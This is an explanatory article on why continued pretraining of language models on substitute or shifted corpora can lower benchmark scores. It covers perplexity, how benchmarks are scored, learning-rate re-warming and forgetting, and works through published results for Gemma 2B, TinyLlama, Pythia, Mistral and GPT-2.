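# How continued pretraining on a shifted or lower-quality dataset can degrade a language model's benchmark performance

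## Continued pretraining and how a language model is scored

A language model that has finished its general training can score lower on standard tests after training on billions more words. This is puzzling because the model gained its abilities by training on text.

In *Relaxed Recursive Transformers*, Bae, Fisch and colleagues (2024) trained Google's small open model Gemma 2B on 60 billion more tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and its average score on seven tests fell from 61.7% to 58.6%. They trained two other models the same way, and one improved while the other barely changed. The meaning of these scores depends on how each test converts a model's probabilities into a percentage, and on what text the model saw in its original and continued pretraining.

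### Loss and perplexity

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers inside the network, so that the tokens that really did come next receive more probability. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, write the quantity that training pushes down as

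$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the text and $w_t$ is the token at position $t$. This is the loss: the average negative log-probability of the correct next token. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. A correct token that the model gave a probability of one half costs 0.69 nats, and one that it gave a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6.

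Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, $e^L$, and lower is better. Gemma 2B began with a perplexity of 11.46 on one public test set, which corresponds to a loss of $\ln 11.46 \approx 2.44$ nats. This is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among eleven or twelve equally likely tokens at each step. Reducing the loss by 0.1 nats lowers the perplexity by a little under 10%.

Perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so comparing it between models can be misleading. Gemma, for example, has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, while other small models have 32,000 or 50,000. Because of this dependence on the tokeniser, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, prefer bits per byte, which is the loss per token multiplied by the number of tokens per byte of text and divided by $\ln 2$. At the 0.293 tokens per byte that they measured for an older tokeniser, a loss of 2.44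 nats is about 1.03 bits per byte. Some kinds of text are also harder to predict than others. The safe comparison is therefore between one model's scores on the same test set before and after continued pretraining.

### How a benchmark scores a base model

A base model has been pretrained on general text but not yet trained to follow instructions. Given a question, it may well continue with another question, because text on the web often does. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to answer requests in a chat format. Testers therefore tend to score the two differently. *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense test in more than a hundred languages, has instruction-tuned models write out an answer, but for base models it only compares the probabilities they assign to the answers provided.

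The tester appends each candidate answer to the question and adds up the log probabilities that the model gives to the answer's tokens. The candidate with the highest total counts as the model's choice, without the model generating any text.

In an invented example, a question asks how to stop a door from slamming in the wind, and the candidate answers are "Paint it" and "Put a heavy wedge under it". Suppose the model gives "Paint" a probability of 0.01 and then "it" a probability of 0.25. The logarithms are −4.6 and −1.4, which sum to −6.0. The right answer has six words, and each one lowers the sum, so its total might be −13.1.

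| Candidate answer | Log-probability | Characters | Log-probability per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint it | −6.0 | 8 | −0.75 |
| Put a heavy wedge under it | −13.1 | 26 | −0.50 |

The model picks "Paint it" on raw totals, mostly because that answer is short. EleutherAI's note *multiple choice normalization* describes this bias towards short continuations. Dividing each total by the answer's length corrects for the bias, and in this example the model then picks the right answer. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) applies length normalisation to four common tests whose answers vary a good deal in length (HellaSwag, ARC-Easy, PIQA and OpenBookQA) and uses raw totals elsewhere. Another correction subtracts the log-probability that the answer would have without the question, so that a stock phrase doesn't score higher just because it is common.

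Each question then contributes 0 or 1. If further training lowered the log-probability of the wedge answer from −13.1 to −19 and left the other answer's unchanged, the model would keep full credit, because the wedge answer would still score higher per character (−0.73 against −0.75). At −20 the model would get no credit. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) make the same point about improvement in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, noting that a model can assign steadily more probability to the correct answer without gaining accuracy until that answer scores higher than the alternatives.

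Most published scores for base models are few-shot, meaning that the prompt begins with a few worked examples, commonly five, from which the model can infer the task and the format. Few-shot accuracy is the share of test questions the model answers correctly with such a prompt. How good a given accuracy is depends partly on how many answer options each question has. WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to, has two options per question, so 54% is barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The same score is respectable on a four-option science test, where guessing would get about 25%.

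The test format can affect a model's score more than the training does. Testers can score the full text of each answer, as above, or list the answers with letters and compare only the probabilities of A, B, C and D. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) reports both scores for several models on the harder half of ARC, a set of school science questions. Falcon-7B scored 40.2% on full answers and 25.9% on letters, which is about chance. Mistral-7B scored 50.1% on full answers and 72.4% on letters. Falcon evidently encoded some of the relevant knowledge but could not connect it to a letter. Qian and colleagues report a more extreme case, in which two defensible set-ups ranked six Norwegian models in largely opposite order. Those models were small and at an early stage of training, where scores are noisy, so the reversal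 is probably close to the worst case. Still, a before-and-after difference of two or three points is weak evidence that the model changed unless everything about the test stayed fixed.

### Continued pretraining, uptraining and fine-tuning

Continued pretraining is further next-token training of a pretrained model on a large body of text. The loss formula usually stays the same when training resumes, but the text, the amount of it, and sometimes the model change. Fine-tuning uses a smaller dataset chosen for a task, domain or behaviour, such as a set of instructions with good responses. The two differ in scale and purpose, but no specific number of tokens separates them.

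Uptraining is continued pretraining with a small share of the original compute, usually after a change to the model's architecture. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) introduced the word in this sense in *GQA*, where they sought to make models faster without training new ones. A Transformer, the standard design for language models, processes earlier text through many parallel "heads", and loading the stored data for all of them at every step is slow. They averaged the weight matrices that produce this data so that each group of heads shared one set, then trained the altered model for another 5% of its original steps. On their largest model, average quality across seven tasks went from 47.2 to 47.1, and the time per sample fell from 1.51 seconds to 0.28. They credit the idea to Komatsuzaki and colleagues (2022), who converted ordinary models into ones with many specialised sub-networks.

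Ainslie and colleagues worked at Google on a Google model. They ran the extra 5% on the original dataset with the original settings, so their model had to adjust only to the new structure.

Later users of the word mostly lacked that advantage. *Linearizing Large Language Models* (2024) presents SUPRA, a method that converts Transformers into recurrent networks, an older design with a fixed-size memory. A footnote takes the term "uptraining" from Ainslie and colleagues and defines it as "continued training with a modified architecture", whereas fine-tuning usually means continued training on a different dataset. SUPRA does both, since it changes the architecture and trains the model on public data because the original data are proprietary. The paper elsewhere calls this step fine-tuning, and it suggests that lower-quality data may explain part of the drop in scores. Bae and colleagues use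 "uptraining" more broadly still, applying it to Gemma 2B with its architecture unchanged. In practice, the word means that the extra training was short, whether or not the data changed.

### The corpora

Few companies release their pretraining data, so researchers who continue training someone else's model often need to substitute a public dataset for the original. They tend to use the same few datasets, most of which draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages going back to 2008.

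- The Pile combines 22 English sources into 825 GiB of text. By weight only 18% of it is filtered Common Crawl, with much of the rest coming from biomedical papers, books, code and court opinions.
- RedPajama is an open imitation of the data behind Meta's first LLaMA models, 1.2 trillion tokens from seven sources, which Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *RedPajama*, describe. (A second version under the same name is web-only.)
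- SlimPajama is RedPajama after cleaning. According to Cerebras' *SlimPajama-627B*, the removal of very short documents and duplicates took out 49.6% of the bytes and left 627 billion tokens.
- RefinedWeb consists entirely of Common Crawl pages, heavily filtered and deduplicated.
- FineWeb is a much larger dataset of the same web-only kind.
- PG19 holds 28,752 Project Gutenberg books published before 1919, about 11 GB. It comes from *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* (2019), which introduced it as a test of prediction over long texts.

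These datasets overlap. SlimPajama is a subset of RedPajama, so a model that improves on one tends to improve on the other. Common Crawl and C4, an earlier filtered crawl, together supply 87% of RedPajama and 79% of SlimPajama. RefinedWeb and FineWeb also draw on Common Crawl, so all four share a source even where the selected pages differ.

Researchers use PG19 both as a test set and as training data, so scores on it need careful interpretation. One pass over the Pile includes two and a half passes over PG19. RedPajama also includes PG19, which became its only dedicated book source after Weber and colleagues withdrew another book collection, Books3, over copyright. SlimPajama's documentation lists the PG19 licence for its books portion. RefinedWeb and FineWeb do not have PG19 as a component, although a web crawl may pick up copies of old books. A good PG19 perplexity from a model trained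 on the Pile, RedPajama or SlimPajama may partly reflect familiarity with the collection.

Weber and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on RedPajama, a dataset built to reproduce LLaMA's training data, and it scored 4.1 points below the LLaMA model of the same size on a broad suite of tests. It trailed only on tasks scored by comparing probabilities, and the two models were about level on tasks where they wrote out answers. Weber and colleagues suspect several causes, including hardware that forced a lower learning rate and gaps in the published description of LLaMA's data.

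### Different text and worse text

A distribution shift is a difference between the text a model first trained on and the text it trains on next. It can be measured without judging the quality of either corpus. In *SlimPajama-DC*, Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) compared how often each token occurs in various sources, using KL divergence, a measure of how badly one distribution predicts data from another. RefinedWeb, books, C4 and Common Crawl were fairly similar to one another, as were the code site GitHub and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Scientific papers differed from the other sources in their use of symbols, which does not make them low-quality text.

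Whether one dataset is worse than another depends on what it is used for. Some text is poor for almost any purpose. SlimPajama, for example, dropped documents under 200 characters because they typically contained only metadata. For other text, filters often measure quality by resemblance to a well-regarded source. RedPajama, following LLaMA, ranked web pages by how predictable they were to a small model trained on Wikipedia and discarded the least predictable group, then discarded pages that were too unlike those Wikipedia cites. Such filters treat text as lower quality because it differs from the reference source.

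Training new models from scratch on each corpus, with the same number of tokens, gives a cleaner comparison. These models have no earlier training to forget, so a lower score reflects the corpus itself. Shen and colleagues report that a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 330 billion tokens of RedPajama averaged 38.0 on four tests, while one trained on the full SlimPajama mixture averaged 40.0. A two-point difference between two models is modest evidence, and the ranking depends on the test. Among their SlimPajama mixtures, the one made only of Common Crawl scored highest on ARC and lowest on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions.

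### The learning rate

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and it follows a schedule over a training run. Shen and colleagues used a typical schedule, in which the rate rose from near zero to its peak over the first 150 steps, then fell linearly to 10% of the peak over the rest of the run. The initial rise, called a warm-up, keeps the earliest and least reliable updates small. At two million tokens per step, 330 billion tokens is about 165,000 steps, so the warm-up took roughly a thousandth of the run.

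Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training is called annealing. It lets the weights settle, and released models have usually been through it. Anyone who resumes training must either stay at the low final rate, at which the model learns slowly from new text, or raise the rate again, which is called re-warming. Re-warming lets the model learn faster from the new text but also moves the weights further from the values they reached on the old text.

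### Catastrophic forgetting

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network the addition facts involving one (1 + 1, 2 + 1 and so on), then the facts involving two. As it learned the second set, it lost most of the first. They saw the same effect when they replicated a classic experiment in which people learn two lists of word pairs in turn. The network forgot far more of the first list than people do. This happened because the same weights stored both sets of answers, and the second stage of training adjusted them to fit only the second set. McCloskey and Cohen called the effect catastrophic interference, though it is now usually called catastrophic forgetting. Remedies include replay, which mixes earlier training data, or a substitute for it, into later training, and distillation, which trains a model to match the output probabilities of another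 model, possibly an earlier version of itself. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Continual Learning in Transition* that continued pretraining differs from the classic setting because it has no labelled tasks, only one stream of text after another. Forgetting in a language model therefore means any rise in loss on earlier data, or any decline in an earlier ability, that later training causes, even if it is much milder than in the 1989 experiments.

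## Measured losses when models are trained without their original data

Bae and colleagues measured how continued pretraining changes ordinary models as a control for an experiment on shrinking models by reusing their layers. Gemma 2B passes each token through 18 layers, whereas their altered version stores nine and runs through them twice, which roughly halves the number of weights. This change damages the model, which then needs further training. Google has not released Gemma's pretraining data, so the researchers used SlimPajama instead. A low score afterwards could come from the reused layers or from the training on SlimPajama, so they gave the same training to models with unaltered architectures.

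### Gemma, TinyLlama and Pythia on SlimPajama

The three unaltered models differed widely in their earlier training. Gemma 2B had trained on 3 trillion tokens of undisclosed text. Pythia 1B, a research model, had trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile. TinyLlama 1.1B, an open model modeled on Meta's Llama 2, was an early checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training. Of an eventual 3 trillion tokens, it had trained on 105 billion, consisting of 73 billion from SlimPajama and 32 billion of program code.

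Each of the three models was then trained on SlimPajama with the same settings, for 15 billion tokens and, apparently in a separate run, for 60 billion. At about 2 million tokens per step, the runs took roughly 7,500 and 30,000 steps. The learning rate rose to 0.0002 during a warm-up that lasted 200 steps in one case and 800 in the other, then fell along a cosine curve.

The table shows perplexity on three corpora and percentage accuracy on seven tests. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage from a novel. In HellaSwag, it chooses the most likely continuation of a short description. In PIQA, it chooses the solution to a practical problem, and in OpenBookQA, it answers elementary science questions. Each cell shows the score before training on SlimPajama, after 15 billion tokens, and after 60 billion.

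| Test | Gemma 2B | TinyLlama 1.1B | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlimPajama perplexity | 11.46 → 10.76 → 10.58 | 12.26 → 9.87 → 9.59 | 15.68 → 13.46 → 12.83 |
| RedPajama perplexity | 8.18 → 8.47 → 8.44 | 9.37 → 8.24 → 8.12 | 9.90 → 9.95 → 9.76 |
| PG19 perplexity | 13.52 → 13.08 → 12.71 | 11.94 → 10.73 → 10.42 | 12.05 → 13.38 → 13.57 |
| LAMBADA | 63.1 → 63.5 → 60.3 | 43.3 → 49.2 → 51.6 | 57.5 → 55.0 → 53.0 |
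| HellaSwag | 71.4 → 68.5 → 67.9 | 42.2 → 46.3 → 48.8 | 49.1 → 49.0 → 50.2 |
| PIQA | 78.1 → 77.0 → 76.9 | 66.8 → 68.8 → 68.6 | 70.4 → 71.0 → 71.1 |
| WinoGrande | 65.0 → 63.5 → 63.5 | 53.4 → 54.0 → 54.1 | 52.8 → 53.6 → 54.8 |
| ARC-easy | 72.3 → 67.6 → 64.9 | 44.7 → 48.2 → 49.9 | 51.9 → 51.8 → 51.9 |
| ARC-challenge | 41.9 → 38.1 → 37.2 | 23.2 → 26.0 → 26.2 | 26.7 → 28.2 → 27.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 40.2 → 42.6 → 39.6 | 29.2 → 32.2 → 32.8 | 33.4 → 32.8 → 31.6 |
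| Average of the seven tests | 61.7 → 60.1 → 58.6 | 43.3 → 46.4 → 47.4 | 48.8 → 48.8 → 48.6 |

After 60 billion tokens, Gemma predicted SlimPajama better by about 0.08 nats per token but scored lower on all seven tests. Prediction can improve while accuracy falls because accuracy depends only on which answer scores highest. ARC-easy fell by 7.4 points and ARC-challenge by 4.7, and these two science tests account for more than half of the fall in the average. PIQA, WinoGrande and OpenBookQA each fell by 1.5 points or less.

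Some of these differences are too small to interpret. OpenBookQA has only 500 questions, so a score of 40% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Gemma's loss on ARC-easy, about 175 of roughly 2,400 questions, is far more than chance would explain. Scores for the same model also vary between laboratories. *Linearizing Large Language Models* reports scores for the released Gemma 2B that are within 0.6 points of those from Bae and colleagues on HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande and ARC-challenge. On ARC-easy the two differ by 1.7 points, probably because only Bae and colleagues normalised that test for answer length.

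Bae and colleagues write that, for Gemma, "all few-shot performance metrics gradually decreased". This holds for the 60-billion-token run but not for the shorter one, after which LAMBADA was up 0.4 points and OpenBookQA up 2.4. The WinoGrande score was the same after both runs. The OpenBookQA rise amounts to twelve questions and may well be noise, as may a fall of the same size on that test. Bae's doctoral dissertation, *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025), repeats the sentence unchanged, although it warns elsewhere of "inherent randomness in few-shot accuracy" and recommends perplexity as the steadier measure.

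Gemma's perplexity improved on SlimPajama but got slightly worse on RedPajama, even though SlimPajama is a cleaned subset of RedPajama. This may be because Gemma became worse at predicting the text that the cleaning removed, which was mostly duplicated. The released Gemma's original training data may have included many of those often-copied pages.

Pythia's average over seven tests held steady, but its scores on individual tests changed. It gained 2.0 points on WinoGrande and 1.1 on HellaSwag, and lost 4.5 on LAMBADA. Its perplexity on PG19 rose from 12.05 to 13.57, or 0.12 nats. Both of the clear losses were on text from books. SlimPajama, unlike the Pile, is mostly web pages, so Pythia probably lost some familiarity with literary prose and gained a little elsewhere.

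### How far the data explain Gemma's decline

Bae and colleagues attribute Gemma's decline to SlimPajama being different from Gemma's pretraining data and lower in quality. They could not measure either factor, because outsiders cannot compare SlimPajama with the original data, which the paper describes only as "potentially well-curated". Their guess is reasonable, especially because Google gave more weight to high-quality text towards the end of Gemma's pretraining. But the main evidence for a quality gap in this experiment is the same drop in scores that the gap is supposed to explain.

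TinyLlama had already trained on SlimPajama and it improved, but this does not show whether familiar data protected it or whether it had trained too little to have much performance to lose. Sixty billion tokens is 2% of what Gemma had already trained on, 20% of what Pythia had, and 57% of what this TinyLlama checkpoint had. A model at such an early stage would probably gain from almost any reasonable English text. TinyLlama's data mix also changed, because about 30% of its earlier tokens were code. The switch to SlimPajama alone therefore moved its training closer to the English prose of the tests.

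Scores from later in TinyLlama's original training run suggest that the learning rate schedule also mattered. That run averaged 47.1% at 503 billion tokens, about 400 billion after the early checkpoint. The SlimPajama run averaged 47.4% with only 60 billion. The two runs used similar text, so the most likely explanation is that the short run annealed its learning rate all the way down, while the original run still had most of its schedule left.

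The finished TinyLlama would have been a better control, because it had been trained on 3 trillion tokens and SlimPajama was not new to it. Bae and colleagues tested that model, which averaged 53.1%, but do not report training it further. If its scores had held steady with more training on SlimPajama, there would be much stronger evidence that the new data hurt Gemma's performance.

Pythia comes closer to isolating the effect of a distribution shift because it had finished pretraining and its original data are public and known to differ from SlimPajama. Its loss on SlimPajama fell by 0.20 nats, more than twice as much as Gemma's, so it adapted more to the new text. Its average score still barely moved, so a distribution shift alone is not enough to lower it.

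Bae and colleagues suggest that SlimPajama may limit how well a model trained on it can perform. The scores are consistent with this. TinyLlama reached 53.1% after training on 3 trillion tokens of SlimPajama and code. The released Gemma scored well above that, at 61.7%, so its score had room to fall, while Pythia started below it, at 48.8%. However, Gemma has about twice as many weights as TinyLlama outside the embeddings (the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back), so some of its lead comes from size.

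The best evidence that the data were not the only cause is in an appendix by Bae and colleagues. They took the unaltered Gemma and Pythia models that had already seen 60 billion tokens of SlimPajama and trained them on another 15 billion from the same corpus, with the same batch size and learning rate. Gemma's average fell again, from 58.6% to 57.3%. Its perplexity on SlimPajama rose from 10.58 to 11.03, which is worse than after the first 15 billion tokens. More SlimPajama text, whatever its quality, should not make a model worse at predicting SlimPajama. The training procedure is the more likely cause, probably because it returned the models to a high learning rate.

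The same extra stage did Pythia little harm. Its SlimPajama perplexity rose from 12.83 to 12.86, and its average accuracy rose from 48.6% to 49.3%. Bae and colleagues do not comment on the difference between the two models. If Gemma lost 1.3 points when training restarted without a change of data, restarting may also have caused some of its initial 3.1-point fall. A run at a lower learning rate would have tested this, but they report only one rate for the unaltered models and no repeat runs with a different random seed.

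Gemma's training passages also became shorter, from about 8,000 tokens in its original training to 2,048 in the SlimPajama runs. The other two models had trained at 2,048 from the start. The results don't show whether this difference mattered.

### The choice of baseline

Gemma's decline changes the standard for judging the altered models. The best of them reuses layers but makes a small, separate adjustment for each pass through a shared layer. It does this with LoRA modules, which are pairs of thin matrices whose product adjusts a larger weight matrix. This version has 1.6 billion weights outside the embeddings, compared with 2.0 billion in the original, and averaged 58.4% after training on 60 billion tokens of SlimPajama.

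The original Gemma scored 61.7%, and the Gemma trained on SlimPajama for 60 billion more tokens scored 58.6%. Bae and colleagues compare their altered model's 58.4% with the lower score, but describe the model as "on par with the original model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens". They label the 58.6% correctly elsewhere in the paper. In the abstract, which they kept for publication at the ICLR conference in 2025, they claim only that their models can recover "most of the performance" of the original, which is accurate because 58.4 is about 95% of 61.7.

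The further-trained Gemma is a fair baseline for measuring how much reusing layers lowers performance. Both models trained on the same corpus for the same number of tokens, so any harm from SlimPajama or the learning rate should affect both. In the extra 15-billion-token stage, the altered model was also trained to give answers after only one pass through its layers, and its average fell from 58.4% to 56.2%. The unaltered Gemma lost 1.3 points over the same stage without that objective, so the objective itself accounts for about 0.9 points of the altered model's 2.2-point drop.

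The same baseline makes the altered model look better than it should to someone deciding which model to run, because the released Gemma is free to download and scores 3.3 points higher. The altered model is faster and smaller, but a user who chooses it gives up those 3.3 points.

A baseline that gets worse with training also makes another model's progress toward it look faster than it is. After 15 billion tokens, the altered model scored 55.5% and the control, an unaltered Gemma, scored 60.1%, a gap of 4.6 points. In the 60-billion-token comparison, the gap was 0.2 points, because the altered model had gained 2.9 points and the control had lost 1.5. The control's decline therefore accounted for about a third of the narrowing.

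The two models in the final comparison were also trained somewhat differently. The altered model learned partly through distillation from an unaltered Gemma that had trained on only 15 billion tokens of SlimPajama and still scored 60.1%, while the control learned from the text alone. In shorter tests on altered models, distillation added between 0.9 and 1.7 points. The comparison therefore reflects both the loss from reusing layers and the gain from distillation.

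For TinyLlama, Bae and colleagues used the other kind of baseline, the early checkpoint without further training, because SlimPajama was already the model's training corpus. The altered TinyLlama, with half the layers, scored 44.3% against the checkpoint's 43.3%, and they report that it surpassed the original. But the unaltered TinyLlama scored 47.4% after training on the same 60 billion tokens, 3.1 points more than the altered version. In all three model families, they chose the lower of the two available baselines, although the difference for Pythia was only 0.2 points. They give a reason for each choice and publish all the figures, so readers can make the other comparison.

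In the dissertation, Bae altered two smaller Pythia models and trained them on 15 billion tokens of the Pile, their original training corpus, with the released models as baselines. The larger model, which had 410 million weights before the alteration, fell from 43.8% to 41.5%. Because the training data came from the same corpus, most of the drop probably reflects the loss of half the layers.

The released model is an imperfect baseline for measuring the effect of an alteration. The smaller Pythia model, with 160 million weights, lost half its layers and was then trained further. Its average benchmark score rose from 34.5% to 35.6%, mainly because its LAMBADA score rose from 13.5% to 21.0%. The extra training probably helped, since removing layers is unlikely to have done so, and an unaltered model with the same extra training might have gained more. Studies of altered models should therefore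 compare them with both the released model and an unaltered model that has had the same extra training.

### Mistral-7B converted to a recurrent network

*Linearizing Large Language Models* is an example of a study without the second baseline. The paper applies its conversion method, SUPRA, to the open model Mistral-7B and then trains the converted model on RefinedWeb.

| Test | Released Mistral-7B | Converted, 20 billion tokens | Converted, 100 billion tokens |
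|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 81.0 | 74.8 | 77.1 |
| PIQA | 82.1 | 80.1 | 80.4 |
| WinoGrande | 74.0 | 67.4 | 70.3 |
| ARC-easy | 80.9 | 74.6 | 75.9 |
| ARC-challenge | 53.8 | 42.3 | 45.8 |
| MMLU | 62.4 | 28.0 | 34.2 |
| Average | 72.4 | 61.2 | 64.0 |

MMLU is a large set of four-option exam questions on subjects from law to physics, so a score of 28.0% is only a little above the 25% expected from guessing. The 28.2-point fall on MMLU is more than half of the total loss after 100 billion tokens.

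The paper suggests that the recurrent design, which is probably less expressive, may have contributed to the losses along with the lower-quality data. Several of its results suggest that the architecture was the larger cause. The converted model's scores rose on every test between 20 and 100 billion tokens, which looks like recovery from the change in architecture, whereas Gemma's average kept falling as it was trained on more SlimPajama. None of the recurrent 7-billion-parameter models tested scored above 35% on MMLU, including RWKV-5, whose developers trained it from scratch on other data. In a smaller experiment, two ways of converting the same 1-billion-parameter Transformer gave HellaSwag scores of 57.0% and 40.6% after training on the same 10 billion tokens, so the 16-point difference came from the conversion method.

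RefinedWeb may still have done some harm. Training an unconverted Mistral-7B on it, as Bae and colleagues did with Gemma and SlimPajama, would test this. Without that run, the fall in MMLU from 62.4% to 34.2% is weak evidence about the effect of the data.

### GPT-2 trained on old books

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Composing Sparse Attention via Learned Grouping*, report a much larger loss in a model whose architecture did not change. They trained all the weights of the smallest version of GPT-2 (124 million parameters, released by OpenAI in 2019) on PG19 for 4,000 steps. The model's perplexity on PG19 improved from 42.8 to 36.4, but its scores fell by 1.1 points on HellaSwag, 1.7 on ARC-easy, 2.6 on PIQA and 24.8 on LAMBADA, where it dropped from 32.6% to 7.8%.

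LAMBADA and PG19 both draw on books, but LAMBADA's novels are modern and PG19's books were published before 1919, which may help explain why training on PG19 lowers LAMBADA scores so much. LAMBADA also requires the model to produce one exact word without a list of options, so a fairly small change in the probabilities it assigns to words could turn many right answers into wrong ones.

The full training run that lost 24.8 points on LAMBADA was a comparison for the paper's own method, which freezes the original weights and trains only a small added component. Other results in the paper show that GPT-2 can learn PG19 without such a large loss. When Yao and colleagues trained the same model with LoRA modules, it reached a better PG19 perplexity of 31.2 and lost only 1.5 points on LAMBADA. They also report a perplexity of 31.4 for another full training run on PG19, compared with 36.4 for the first.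 The settings of the two full runs must have differed in some way, and the 24.8-point loss comes from only one of them.

They also varied the learning rate for LoRA on an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B. At 0.00001, perplexity fell from 17.9 to 16.1 and LAMBADA accuracy stayed at 69.1%. At ten times that rate, perplexity rose to 20.8 and LAMBADA accuracy fell to 16.4%. The method and the number of steps were the same, so the difference came from the learning rate. A large fall after training on new text may therefore be due more to the training settings than to the text.

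### TinyLlama on educational text

Models that have finished pretraining can also improve when trained further on substitute data. In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) converted ordinary models into ones that reuse layers and trained an unconverted model for comparison, as Bae and colleagues did. Their unconverted model was TinyLlama, which had already completed its full pretraining on 3 trillion tokens.

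They trained it in two ways. One run used 26 billion tokens, split equally among FineWeb-Edu (educational pages selected from FineWeb), a general set of instructions and answers from Nvidia, and a similar set for mathematics. They removed the speaker tags, leaving the exchanges as plain text. The other run used 26 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu alone, followed by the same mixture, for 52 billion in all. The table compares the scores from both runs with those that Bae and colleagues measured for the released model.

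| Test | Released TinyLlama | Mixture only | FineWeb-Edu, then mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-easy | 55.4 | 61.2 | 62.5 |
| ARC-challenge | 30.1 | 35.2 | 36.5 |
| HellaSwag | 59.2 | 58.9 | 60.3 |
| WinoGrande | 59.1 | 60.5 | 59.6 |
| PIQA | 73.3 | 71.4 | 72.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 36.0 | 39.2 | 39.4 |
| Average of these six | 52.2 | 54.4 | 55.2 |

Two teams produced these figures and may have set up the tests differently, so differences of a point or two mean little. The gains of five to seven points on ARC, the science tests on which Gemma lost most, are probably real, though their exact size is uncertain. Educational pages and worked answers are close to the material ARC covers, and much of the mixture was written as questions and answers, which may have helped the model with the test format.

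In the earlier experiment, TinyLlama may have improved simply because it was an early checkpoint. This result helps address that problem, because a finished model still improved on most tests when trained on different text. However, TinyLlama was much weaker than Gemma, with an average nearly ten points lower, so it had more room to gain.

When McLeish and colleagues trained their models on about 50 billion tokens of mathematical web pages alone, scores on HellaSwag, ARC and OpenBookQA fell slightly. They introduced a broader mixture of text to address this.

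### Mistral NeMo on curated text

A larger model gave a more mixed result. In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) describe Nvidia's Minitron method, which removes parts of a model and then repairs the damage by distillation from the intact original. They wanted to shrink Mistral NeMo 12B, among other models, but had no access to its private training data. They found that the original was a poor teacher on text from a different dataset, and suspected that this was because each token occurred with a different frequency. They therefore trained the intact model on the new dataset first, a step they call teacher correction.

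The correction used about 100 billion tokens from a dataset Nvidia curated for continued pretraining. Sreenivas and colleagues set the peak learning rate to one-fifth of the model's original peak, used 120 warm-up steps, and kept the original batch size and decay schedule. They tested the model before and after the correction.

| Test | Released Mistral NeMo 12B | After about 100 billion tokens |
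|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 82.2 | 82.7 |
| ARC-challenge | 65.1 | 62.3 |
| MMLU | 69.0 | 70.1 |
| HellaSwag | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.4 | 55.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 49.8 | 48.3 |
| XL-Sum (summarising news) | 33.4 | 31.9 |
| MBPP (short Python exercises) | 42.6 | 47.9 |
| HumanEval (writing Python functions) | 23.8 | 23.8 |

Four scores rose, four fell and one stayed the same. The average of the nine was 56.4% before and after. Sreenivas and colleagues call the effect minor and suspect that the pattern of gains and losses comes from the dataset. The largest change was a 5.3-point gain on MBPP, but this is weak evidence of a general improvement in programming, because the score on HumanEval, which also tests Python, did not change. The other eight scores fell by 0.6 points on average.

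Mistral NeMo's ARC-challenge score also fell, by 2.8 points compared with Gemma's 4.7, even though Nvidia had selected the new text for the purpose and the learning rate was low relative to the model's original peak. But Mistral NeMo kept its average score while training on more new tokens than Gemma, whose average dropped by 3.1 points on a different set of tests. Mistral NeMo also had about six times as many weights outside the embeddings. The two experiments differ in model size, data selection and learning rate, so comparing them cannot show which of these made the damage smaller.

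## How a different training distribution raises loss on the old one

Pythia's loss on old books rose by 0.12 nats per token after training on SlimPajama, a cleaned corpus. A difference between the new text and the old is enough to cause such a rise, even when the new text is not poor. The definition of the loss can be used to work out how much the loss on the old text would rise if the model adapted fully to the new text.

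### Entropy and KL divergence

Take a single context, meaning the tokens so far in some passage. Let $p(w)$ be the share of the time that token $w$ comes next in the old corpus, and $q(w)$ the probability that the model gives it. Adding and subtracting $\sum p \ln p$ splits the expected loss into two parts:

$$L_{\text{old}} = -\sum_w p(w)\ln q(w) = \underbrace{-\sum_w p(w)\ln p(w)}_{\text{entropy } H(p)} + \underbrace{\sum_w p(w)\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}}_{\text{KL divergence } D(p\,\|\,q)}$$

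The entropy measures how unpredictable the old text is at that point, and no model can have an expected loss below it. The KL divergence is the extra loss from predicting with $q$ when the data come from $p$. It is never negative and is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. For a whole corpus, both parts are averages that weight each context by how often it occurs in the old text.

Continued pretraining doesn't change the entropy of the old text, so any rise in the model's loss on that text is a rise in KL divergence. The true entropy of English prose is unknown, but it cancels when we subtract the loss before training from the loss after. Pythia's 0.12-nat increase in loss on old books is therefore a 0.12-nat increase in KL divergence, though the starting KL divergence is unknown.

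Suppose that in some context the old corpus continues with token A 80% of the time and token B 20%, while the new corpus splits evenly between them. The table gives the loss in nats for three models: one that fits the old text, one that has adapted fully to the new text, and one that fits a mixture of 20% old and 80% new text.

| Model's probabilities for A and B | Loss on old text | Loss on new text |
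|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.500 | 0.916 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.56 and 0.44 | 0.628 | 0.700 |

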